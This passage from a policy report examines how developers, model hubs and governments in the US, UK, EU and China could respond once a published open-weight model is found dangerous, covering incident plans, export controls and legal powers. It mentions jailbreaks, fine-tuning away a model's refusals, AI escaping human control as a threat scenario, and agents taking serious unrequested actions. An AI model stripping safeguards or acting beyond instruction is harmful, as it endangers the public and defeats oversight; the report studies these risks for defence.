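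The model card, a document that accompanies each release, is a more useful provision for responders. DeepSeek promises that the card will state which risks the company assessed, what its own and outside tests found, and why it decided to publish. On day 91, others could then see whether DeepSeek had tested for the newly found danger and how close the result had been, without waiting for the company to answer its email.

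### Incident plans at OpenAI and Z.ai

The most detailed statements about incident plans come from a November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The institute recorded what each company had published about incidents and what some had told it directly.

OpenAI answered that it had formal response plans for key areas of its operations, with protocols specific to AI safety incidents. It described thresholds for escalating a problem, people assigned to lead a response, and staff on call in several departments. It could roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide or restrict particular features, such as tool use. Its example was the overly flattering version of GPT-4o, which it had withdrawn that year.

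OpenAI has since described its arrangements in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company can learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then use its AI Safety Incident Response Plan to decide whether the event counts as an incident, how severe it is and whom to notify inside the company. Response teams look for the cause and contain the problem, and OpenAI determines whether it must report the incident to the authorities. It may review the incident afterwards.

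This is much the same order of work as in computer security, and it would be a good start for almost any incident. The framework describes the plan in about two pages and leaves out the plan's thresholds and named roles. Its pages on incidents also don't distinguish between a model that OpenAI hosts and one whose weights it has published. The difference would be large for gpt-oss, because neither the automated monitoring nor a rollback would reach downloaded copies.

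Under the framework, OpenAI also documents its reasons for accepting a model's risks, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This provision would suit open-weight models well. For gpt-oss, one such condition might be that somebody has trained the model to do better than o3 on the biological tests, since the release decision rested partly on that comparison. If OpenAI listed these conditions before release and gave someone the job of checking them, the list would be a set of triggers for a response.

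Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, gave the institute more complete answers. It reported a written emergency plan for AI safety incidents, with a threshold for starting a response, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. It said it had held at least one full live drill or simulation in the previous 12 months. It had also arranged contacts at government agencies for particular risks, such as biology or hacking, with a protocol for communicating within 24 hours. It said it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this.

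According to its answers, Z.ai had something for all five parts of a playbook, which is more than the available evidence shows for DeepSeek or OpenAI. Z.ai supplied these answers itself, and the institute does not reproduce the plan behind them. But they show why the lack of a published playbook is weak evidence that a company has no plan, since a search limited to published playbooks would have missed Z.ai's commander, roster and drill.

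| Part of a playbook | DeepSeek, policy of December 2026 | OpenAI, survey answer and later framework | Z.ai, survey answer of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Poor or unstable safety results; no threshold reported for published weights | Escalation thresholds and rules for judging severity, not published | A threshold, not published |
| Decision-maker | Ethics committee oversees the policy and receives reports of major incidents | Response leads, not named publicly | A named incident commander |
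| Actions | Change training data, training method or detection systems | Roll back a model, restrict features, fix the cause | Roll back a model, tighten safeguards, restrict features |
| Contacts | A public channel for incoming reports | Authorities, where a report is required or advisable | Government contacts for each kind of risk |
| Rehearsal | None reported | None described, but a real rollback in 2025 | At least one full drill in the previous year |

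OpenAI and Z.ai both emphasize rollback, and both have practised or used it. It is probably the most valuable action a company can rehearse for its hosted models, but like the other actions in the table, it does not affect downloaded copies.

For those copies, Z.ai's framework with Concordia AI calls only for "ecosystem-level responses", and the survey answers add no detail. Z.ai's incident commander would start day 90 with authority, colleagues on duty and a government contact, but would then have to decide what to ask of hubs and hosts. The response would probably still go better than one that had none of these.

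### Google, Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba and Mistral

The Future of Life Institute wrote "No information found" under serious incident reporting frameworks for Google DeepMind and Meta. It wrote the same for OpenAI, even though the same page includes OpenAI's description of its incident plans. The entry therefore means that the institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents, and it doesn't show whether Google and Meta have plans for responding to them.

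The same page does record that Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. "Aims to" makes this a soft commitment, but it specifies when the company would share information and with whom. The institute found no comparable commitment from Meta.

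Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed an agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It covers flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The last category would include a newly discovered danger in an open-weight model, so a company that found one in a rival's model would have an established way to tell the other signatories. How the companies use the agreement is unclear, according to the institute. The four signatories it names are all American, while most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so the company that most needed the warning might well be outside the agreement.

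The institute listed duties under Chinese law for DeepSeek and Alibaba, but no incident plans of the companies' own. DeepSeek has since produced its policy. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they will reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of open release. Moonshot made a similar choice for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer has to make these changes before publishing the weights, so they belong with the release gates.

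In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, with Mistral in last place, and moved Meta up from sixth to fourth. The grades cover safety as a whole, across six areas, so they don't show whether a company has a good emergency contact list or knows whom to call at a model hub. DeepSeek's grade also came several months before its new policy.

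### What hub rules allow

A developer can delete its own model files from a hub without anyone's permission. Hub rules matter when the dangerous files belong to someone else, as they usually do with derivatives, or when the developer does not want to act.

Hugging Face, the largest hub for open-weight models, has a content policy and lets anyone report a model to its staff. It also offers gating, which requires people to request access before downloading the files. The uploader can have the hub approve every request automatically or review each one by hand. Either way, the uploader receives the username and email address of everyone who asks.

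Automatic approval would stop few attackers, but gating would give the developer a list of addresses. On day 91, the developer could write to everyone who had downloaded the model from its official page, warn them of the danger and offer a safer version. The message would still miss people who got the model from a mirror or used a false name. The developer has to turn gating on at release, because the hub cannot recover the addresses of people who downloaded the model without it.

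Gating applies to one set of files at a time. If someone downloads a gated model and uploads a modified copy, the copy is open unless the uploader also restricts it. Hugging Face can list a model's known derivatives together, which would help staff who had to find them all quickly. But the list depends on uploaders naming the model they started from, and someone who has deliberately removed a model's safeguards may not do so.

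GitHub, which mainly hosts software, has rules that come closer to an emergency procedure. It revised them in June 2021, after a dispute about code that demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's email servers. The rules explicitly permit dual-use security material, which helps both attackers and defenders. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict such material to disrupt an ongoing attack. It prefers to put the material behind a login first, and removes it fully only as a last resort. It tries to make restrictions temporary, and owners can appeal. GitHub also recommends that owners post a security contact so that people can raise problems with them directly.

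These rules contain a trigger, a short series of actions and an appeal, which is much of what a hub would need to handle a dangerous model. The trigger fits worst, because GitHub wrote it for attacks already happening, whereas on day 90 Marlin's developer has only a test result from a university. If a hub waited for an attack, it would miss the period when removing a recently published model might do the most good. Acting on every alarming test would sometimes remove useful models by mistake, so the hub would also need a quick way to restore them. A hub could reduce both problems by agreeing in advance which testers it will trust and restricting downloads for a few days while one of them repeats the result.

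## What governments and AI safety institutes have planned

If a hub wanted an outside tester to repeat an alarming result, it would probably turn to an AI safety institute. UK AISI and CAISI already test open-weight models, and governments can warn people whom a developer can't easily reach, such as power grid operators. But confirming a danger only completes the verification stage. Someone in government then has to recognise that they are responsible for acting on the result and know how to respond.

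Most official plans that mention AI grew out of computer security plans, and their definitions of an incident don't fit the invented model Marlin well on day 90.

### The 2024 advice to watch and be ready

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open-weight models at President Biden's direction. It advised the government not to restrict them for now. It recommended that agencies collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act if the evidence warranted it, possibly by restricting access to some models.

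NTIA explains its reasoning in *Public Safety*, the report's chapter on weapons and hacking. The chapter cites an estimate that removing the safeguards from one of Meta's models cost less than $200. But it also states that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than people could find on the internet. The added risk from hacking was unclear, and hackers might not want to spend the time and money to work these models into their methods.

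On that evidence, waiting was reasonable. But once a model is in circulation, governments need to prepare for more than restricting it, for example by drafting warnings and establishing contacts in advance. NTIA's three steps could guide policy over several years, but they don't cover what officials should do immediately.

Wasil, Smith and colleagues came closer to that question the same summer in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). They examined how well the federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three hypothetical threats: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign power stealing a model's weights, and users getting round the safeguards of a publicly released model to develop biological weapons. The third is close to what the university group fears with Marlin. Wasil and colleagues borrowed their approach from fields such as counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where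 officials prepare for threats without knowing when they will come or what form they will take. They found gaps and recommended ways to fill them. Their study describes the government's preparedness before it had written most of its guidance on AI incidents.

### CISA's playbooks

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the US agency with the most experience handling cyber emergencies. In November 2021 it published two playbooks for federal agencies, one for attacks and one for software flaws. In January 2025 it added the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a voluntary guide to sharing information between the government and companies that build or use AI.

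| Part of a playbook | Federal playbooks, 2021 | AI collaboration playbook, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious attack on a federal agency, or a software flaw that attackers are already using | An attack on an AI system, or a flaw in one |
| Decision-maker | The agency that owns the systems, with CISA coordinating | Each company for its own systems, with CISA coordinating |
| Actions | Checklists for finding, containing and repairing the damage | Checklists of what to tell CISA, which studies the information and passes on warnings |
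| Contacts | CISA's reporting channels | CISA's reporting channels and its industry partners |
| Rehearsal | Agencies should hold regular exercises | CISA drew on two tabletop exercises from 2024 |

These playbooks contain more than most AI developers have published, but Marlin would not trigger any of them on day 90. The federal playbooks might apply later if attackers used Marlin to find and exploit a flaw in common software. Even then, the response would address only that flaw, and the model would remain available for finding others.

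The AI playbook defines an incident too narrowly to cover some harmful uses of open-weight models. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the definition, under which an incident must threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, a related system or the information stored on them, "without lawful authority". Downloading Marlin is lawful, and retraining a private copy until it stops refusing dangerous requests is usually lawful too, because many open licences allow any modification. A person could therefore turn Marlin into an assistant for planning an attack without causing an AI cybersecurity incident under this definition.

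NIST is aware of this boundary. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, considers the different parts AI can play in an incident. Incidents in which AI is the victim or target fit the definition NIST shares with CISA, but those in which AI helps an attacker, for example by making a phishing message more convincing, appear to fall outside it.

This problem only partly applies to hosted models. McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, argued at the same NIST workshop that misuse becomes a security matter once a model has guardrails. If someone gets a hosted model to answer a request it is supposed to refuse, the host has had a security incident. If the same person makes that request of a copy on their own computer, they break no host's rules, so no security team has an incident to handle.

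### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan encourages developers to publish weights and includes a short passage on responding to AI incidents. That passage describes the risk that AI systems will fail and disrupt critical services.

America's AI Action Plan gives NIST and CAISI the job of working with industry to include AI in the standards, frameworks and equipment of incident response teams. The plan's example, quoted in the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, is "fly-away kits", the gear a team takes to the site of an incident. The plan also asks for changes to CISA's playbooks. According to R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, the revised playbooks would account for risks specific to AI and require agencies' security chiefs to coordinate with their chief AI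 officers, privacy officials and CAISI. Each agency would then revise its own playbook to match. Another item encourages agencies to share information about weaknesses in AI systems.

The link to CAISI is probably the most useful of these for open-weight models, because it would connect the people who test models with the people who defend networks. But the plan relies on an agency to notice something wrong and consult CAISI. With Marlin, CAISI would learn of the danger before any agency had a reason to call, and it would need instructions for alerting agencies.

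Progress on the plan has been slow. Four months after it came out, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, was still urging the government to involve AI companies in revising CISA's playbooks. It also wanted contingency plans for particular AI risks, so that policy could change quickly in an emergency. In the charter for a January hearing, the House Science Committee (2026) asked how the White House science office was coordinating the agencies' work on the plan. NIST did not hold a workshop on AI incidents until May 2026, nearly ten months after the plan's publication. It described the workshop as informing future guidelines.

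At that workshop, Raunak and Cihon described two kinds of guidance that NIST and CAISI planned to write. One would update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI systems. The other would cover misuse and malfunction, focusing on national security and public safety. Their examples of misuse include a criminal using a model to help create a biological weapon, and someone training an uncensored model on another model's answers. The second kind of guidance is the federal work most relevant to a danger like Marlin's, because it would treat an AI model as a possible source of harm to other people.

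Its working definition has its own gap, though. It describes an incident as one in which an AI system "caused harm", and on day 90 Marlin hasn't caused any. The government would have to wait for an attack, or for someone to stretch the definition. NIST could fix this by also counting a credible finding that a model gives serious uplift, much as aviation authorities investigate near misses as well as crashes.

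The workshop brought together several of the people who would have to work together in a real case. Hugging Face had a speaker on the panel about roles and responsibilities, and Google sent a member of its crisis response staff. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguished three activities that people often confuse: information sharing, which happens continuously and in every direction; reporting, which is formally notifying a government body that something has happened; and response, which is what people do about it. Much of what governments have arranged for AI so far is information sharing or reporting.

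Federal agencies have since produced more specific guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) deals with AI agents that take serious actions nobody asked for, mainly during training and testing, but it does not deal with people misusing published weights.

### Who would take charge in Washington

In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and made it industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. Marlin's developer would therefore know whom to contact, but CAISI's stated job of testing, advising and writing standards doesn't include running an emergency response.

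CAISI's management has also been changing. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, in about April 2026 the commerce secretary invited two White House officials, science office head Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI. By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The centre also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Several federal documents now use "super intelligence" as a term for AI.

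This could help in an emergency, because officials who work for the national cyber director can get other agencies' attention faster than a testing centre inside NIST can. It could also leave the centre with fewer senior people to judge whether a result is right. Anyone who wrote down a CAISI contact in the summer should check that it still works.

President Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force that month, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has told AI laboratories to report incidents. If the 120-day period started in mid-October, it will end in mid-February 2027. The force might settle who leads a response, since it has the president's backing and no older programme to protect. Incident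 reports will help it less with open-weight models than with hosted ones, because developers can't monitor the copies that other people run.

According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*, CISA has written internal guidance on major threats, covering what senior officials need to know about the main risks, how prepared the country is and how CISA could respond. As with companies, published documents don't show everything an agency has prepared.

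CISA's response to AI-assisted hacking is the best indication of what it would do about a dangerous model. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, published on November 30, 2026, reports that CISA had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. The attackers used software that has AI agents carry out stages of a break-in. These incidents count against NTIA's suggestion that hackers might not bother with such tools, although the alert covers the attack software and gives no information on how much published weights contributed.

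CISA advises connecting fewer machines to the internet, installing security updates promptly, using stronger logins and giving each account only the access it needs. It reasons that the software lets attackers work faster and against more targets, but that they still use the same techniques and exploit the same flaws, so ordinary defences still work and matter more.

This is a sensible response to a hacking danger, and if Marlin posed one, CISA could quickly send a similar alert to people who are used to receiving them. But the university group found a laboratory danger, so the audience would include DNA suppliers and public health laboratories. Telling them to update their software would not help, and officials would also have to decide how much to reveal about what the model can do.

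The US government has more experience of testing models than it had when Wasil and colleagues studied it in 2024. It also now has a CISA playbook for attacks on AI systems, a White House body that wants to hear about incidents, and a plan to write guidance on misuse. But its public documents still don't contain a procedure that officials could follow in the study's third scenario. They describe many parts of a response, spread across at least four organisations, but contain no rule for which organisation acts first.

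### Emergency plans in Britain, Europe and China

Britain would rely on its general arrangements for emergencies. Under the *Amber Book*, the Cabinet Office's guide to managing crises in central government, one department leads the response to each emergency. In the most serious cases, ministers meet in COBR, the government's crisis committee. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so that department would be the natural lead for a dangerous model. A biological danger would quickly involve health and security officials, and a hacking danger would involve the National Cyber Security Centre.

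This system is well practised and doesn't depend on a narrow definition of an incident, so ministers could use it for Marlin on day 90, but it doesn't give them anything specific to do. The 2023 *National Risk Register* treated AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that develops gradually. For acute risks such as a pandemic or an electricity grid failure, British planners write a reasonable worst-case scenario so departments can work out how many hospital beds or generators they would need. Departments have much less to plan against when a risk is chronic. A sudden discovery about a model that millions of people have downloaded looks much more like an acute risk.

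The European Union has a trigger that comes closer to fitting this case. A scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The panel needs only a reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, so it can send an alert before any attack. If the university group took its results to a panel member, an alert could reach the AI Office within days.

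After an alert, the AI Act lets the Commission consider using its legal powers. But the alert procedure doesn't include a list of hubs and cloud companies for the AI Office to call, or specify who warns laboratories in the 27 member states. The EU does have a detailed plan for a large cyberattack, which could apply once attacks had begun. The plan, which the Council revised in June 2025, gives roles to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

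China, the source of most of the capable open-weight models, added AI to its national emergency plan in a revision published in February 2025. A national plan assigns broad responsibilities, and ministries and local governments work out the details in more specialised plans. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which leads on cyber incidents, would probably play a large part in responding to a dangerous model.

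China's cybersecurity standards committee later wrote a more detailed emergency response guide for generative AI services. It ranks incidents by severity and covers preparation, monitoring, response and review by providers. Like the steps in OpenAI's incident plan, these suit hosted models better than downloaded copies.

Japan's AI safety institute, Japan AISI, assumes that incidents are inevitable and proposes a framework for limiting the damage. It wants organisations that deploy AI to be able to observe their systems and contain them when something goes wrong. It warns that they may otherwise have to shut down far more than necessary. Its summary is written for senior managers and security teams at these organisations, as well as policymakers.

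This kind of containment works on open-weight models, but only one copy at a time. A bank that runs Marlin could isolate its own copy within an hour if it had followed the framework. That would protect the bank from Marlin's failures, but not from other people's use of Marlin. Advice to deployers therefore can't replace a national plan for a danger to third parties.

### What the institutes have agreed to share

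Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The members included the United States and Britain but not China. The network grew out of a statement made in Seoul that May, in which governments said they intended to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The British government said at the time that the cooperation would include sharing information about models' capabilities and risks and monitoring AI harms and incidents.

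The statement expresses an intention to share but sets no deadline, so an institute that finds serious uplift isn't obliged to tell the others promptly. It also doesn't settle whether an institute may share a finding that its own government wants to keep secret, a conflict that could easily arise with biological weapons. The network has concentrated on methods, including joint tests in which several institutes evaluate the same model and compare results. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which reflects that focus.

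Individual institutes can cooperate more closely, and the joint test of Kimi K3 shows that at least UK AISI and CAISI can work together on a live case. If one of them found a danger in Marlin, the other would probably hear about it soon. An institute outside that relationship might learn of it from news reports, and a Chinese developer would not hear of it through the network, where it has no seat.

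### From a test result to a decision

A good testing team doesn't remove the need to decide beforehand what its results will set in motion. Suppose an institute runs a quick test on 1,000 models, including derivatives, and 20 of them really do give serious uplift. The test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will raise 67 alarms, of which 18 are correct:

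18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%

So nearly three in four alarms are false, even though the test is fairly accurate. If a second institute tests the flagged models with a different, equally accurate method, and its mistakes are independent of the first institute's, about 19 models remain and 16 of them are dangerous, which raises the dangerous share to 87%. The real share would be lower, because mistakes are seldom fully independent and both institutes may misjudge a model for the same reason.

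An official who had planned for this would base the response on how many tests had raised an alarm. One alarm would justify privately calling the developer and requesting a second opinion, because a mistake would do little harm. Two alarms would justify warning DNA suppliers and asking hubs to suspend downloads. An official without a plan has to choose between acting on a result that is probably wrong and waiting for a full trial that could take months.

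Institutes could write most of this down without new funding or powers. UK AISI and CAISI would need to agree on which results count as an alarm, how quickly one institute will repeat the other's test, and which office in each government then takes over. The last item is the hardest for CAISI because the office in Washington could currently be the Commerce Department, CISA, the national cyber director or the Super Intelligence Force.

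## Who has legal authority to order or coordinate a response

Even if two governments agreed on which office takes over after a bad test result, that office might have little power to make anyone act. American officials have shown that they can get a hosted model switched off within hours, but they have much less power over weights that a company has already published. The European Commission has a clearer power to demand a model's withdrawal, but it can only make that demand of a developer.

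Three forms of authority matter here, and a government can have one without the others. A power to order removal lets an official compel a developer or hub to take files offline. A duty to report requires someone to tell the government what happened. A responsibility to coordinate requires a particular office to keep developers, hubs, cloud hosts and defenders working from the same information, whether or not anyone has broken a law.

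The answers also depend on who made the model. Marlin, the hypothetical model found to be dangerous on day 90, could come from an American company or from a Chinese company that stores the weights on Hugging Face, an American hub. The dangerous model could also be a derivative of Marlin that somebody uploaded under a false name.

### The June 2026 directive against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as covering all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for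 everyone.

The concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, press reports traced the order to a US company's warning to senior officials. The company had said that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic had seen a demonstration and was unimpressed. The demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

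On June 26 the department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports. Access began to return on July 1.

The department used an export control, a rule that restricts what people may send across a border. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, without first writing a general rule. This makes it one of the fastest tools the US government has. The department cited two legal authorities, a statute on interim controls for emerging technology and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence.

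Neither fits well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners from every country. A larger problem is that using a hosted model may not count as an export at all. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer, but not the weights or source code. BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations, and Mayer Brown lists three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the industry had relied on. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

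The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, perhaps access amounts to handing over the technology. But the same regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States. Skilled people can work backwards from object code to the original program, but that possibility has never brought it under the rule.

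A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The department dropped the licence requirement a week later, which left a court little time to rule. Such challenges are hard to bring anyway, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the statute normally used to challenge agency actions. A company generally has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or breached the Constitution.

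The department's legal theory was doubtful, but it got what it wanted because Anthropic alone controlled every running copy and chose to comply. It is unclear whether the department had a plan, since it had published no threshold for this kind of order and Anthropic received only verbal evidence. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the letter "standardless". Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

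The order also had a drawback, because it gave customers who lost Fable overnight a good reason to want an open-weight model that no government could switch off. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights and advertised access without borders, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), which interprets the release as a response to the order. Z.ai must have been working on the model long before June 12, so the order can at most have affected the timing and the advertising.

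### Why published weights are a harder target

Sending model weights abroad looks much more like an export than providing a chatbot's answers does, because the weights are the working model. On that point, the department's legal position would be stronger than it was against Anthropic. But the export regulations exclude software and technology that have already been published, and posting a file on the internet for anyone to download is a standard way of publishing it.

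The department kept to this position even when it tried to control model weights in general. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. As National Law Review explains, the control did not cover published weights or most models derived from them. A derivative was controlled only if its additional training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model.

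If that model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train, a derivative would have needed a licence only when its extra training exceeded a quarter of that, or 5 × 10^25 operations. Stripping out a model's refusals with a few dozen examples takes a minute fraction of that amount, so the rule exempted the derivatives that are easiest to make and most likely to worry a responder.

The rule also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, so each large open release would have raised the limit. DeepSeek's lower release tiers move in the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it was dropping it. BIS removed the text in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

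The department could try to change the exclusion. It did so in 2020 for certain files that a machine can use to make a gun, which stay under control even when someone posts them online. It could conceivably write a similar rule for dangerous model weights, but officials would have to define which weights the rule covered and defend it in court. They would need to do this work in the months before an emergency.

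Even a valid control would have limited reach. Export controls restrict sending things abroad or giving them to foreigners, so an American who already has Marlin could keep using it. A hub can't check the nationality of everyone who downloads a file, so it would probably do as Anthropic did and remove the model for all users. That would stop official downloads, but Just Security expects controls on open-source models to be porous, since they are meant to keep particular people away from public information. Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

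Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is roughly right that export controls can work after publication only at the right chokepoints, where many users depend on a few suppliers and a rule binding the suppliers affects everyone else. Copies on private machines are not a chokepoint, because their users don't depend on a supplier for access to the model.

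Unpublished weights pass this test because a US developer holds the only copies and the exclusion for published material does not yet apply. If officials learned of a danger a week before release, they might be able to hold the weights back with a letter like the one to Anthropic. The developer could argue, however, that it is free to publish its own technology and that publication takes the weights outside the regulations. The same letter would be much less effective a week after release.

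Controls on computing power are another possible source of authority. Under the November 2026 rule, companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to firms based in China and certain other countries. BIS wrote the rule to stop those firms training advanced models on American chips. Over a year or two, it might delay a dangerous successor to Marlin, but it would not stop someone running Marlin itself on a few rented chips in Ohio.

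### The voluntary review and its gap

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that directed agencies to design a voluntary framework by August 1. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a way for developers to engage with the government before they release a model.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA had 60 days to set up classified tests of hacking ability, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. These tests determine which models count as "covered frontier models". They don't include biology, so they might miss the danger that the university group found in Marlin.

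The order gives nobody the power to block a model, and the president expressly disclaimed any authority to require a licence or clearance for developing or distributing one, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The letter to Anthropic came ten days later. OpenAI then agreed to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A company that has watched a competitor lose two products overnight is likely to treat such a request as more than a request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and has not published it.

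The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign led by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. The campaign set out to defend the value of open models after some officials suggested restricting Chinese ones.

If the reports are right, the government's approach is backwards. It can withdraw its consent to a hosted model later, as it did with Fable, but it gets only one chance to examine an open-weight model before the weights are released. Testers can modify the model as an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is a stronger answer to the common objection that testing is pointless because anyone can strip a model's safeguards than MacCarthy's reply that people can get round the safeguards of closed models too.

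The exclusion does not stop all early testing, since CAISI still examined Kimi K3 while its weights were awaiting release. But the framework seems to give American developers of open-weight models no standing arrangement for hearing the government's concerns in time to act on them.

### Foreign technology and free speech

If Marlin is Chinese, the Commerce Department could also use Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency in 2019 over foreign adversaries' exploitation of American information technology. The order lets the department prohibit dealings in technology from companies that those adversaries, which include China, control or influence. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this power a poor basis for the action against Anthropic because the power was designed for imports, but a Chinese model on an American hub is much closer to an import.

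The department used this power against software in 2024, when it banned the Russian security company Kaspersky from selling its products in the United States or sending updates to American customers. People who already had the software could legally keep using it. An order about Marlin might similarly forbid Hugging Face to distribute the weights and American cloud companies to run them, while leaving copies on private machines in place. But the normal procedure gives the affected company 30 days to answer a preliminary decision, so it would be a slow way to respond in the first weeks after a discovery.

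MacCarthy thinks a ban like this would work better than critics suppose, because attackers need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights or a company such as Amazon to run them, and a US ban could reach both. The argument holds for most businesses and for the largest models. But MacCarthy underrates sites that mirror the weights, and the argument doesn't apply to a model small enough to run on a laptop. MacCarthy concedes that offshore sites and hosts are the real enforcement problem and looks to cooperation with China to solve it.

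Congress also barred officials from using the emergency law behind the 2019 order to restrict "informational materials", a category meant for things like books and films. In 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on the Chinese video app TikTok partly for this reason. It is unclear whether a file of several hundred billion model weights counts as informational material. The customer who sued over Fable has argued that the model does.

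The First Amendment may also limit the government's power to restrict model weights, whoever made the model. American courts have sometimes treated source code as protected speech, but people can't read weights as they can source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. In practice that would mean clear standards and a quick route to a judge, neither of which the June 12 letter provided.

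An official can still ask a hub to remove a file. The hub is a private company and can do so under its own rules, and the government may tell it what a test found. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* that officials may try to persuade private companies to suppress speech but may not coerce them into it. An official who calls Hugging Face about Marlin should therefore have a test result ready and not mention licences.

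### Withdrawal and recall under the EU's AI Act

The European Union has a legal power that the United States lacks. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

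The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on August 2, 2026. On day 90, the university group's finding might reach the scientific panel, which would send the AI Office a qualified alert. The Commission could then run its own evaluation of Marlin, which would need no access from the developer because the weights are open. The AI Office could also open a structured dialogue, in which the developer could offer commitments for the Commission to make binding. If the dialogue failed or seemed inadequate, the Commission would request measures.

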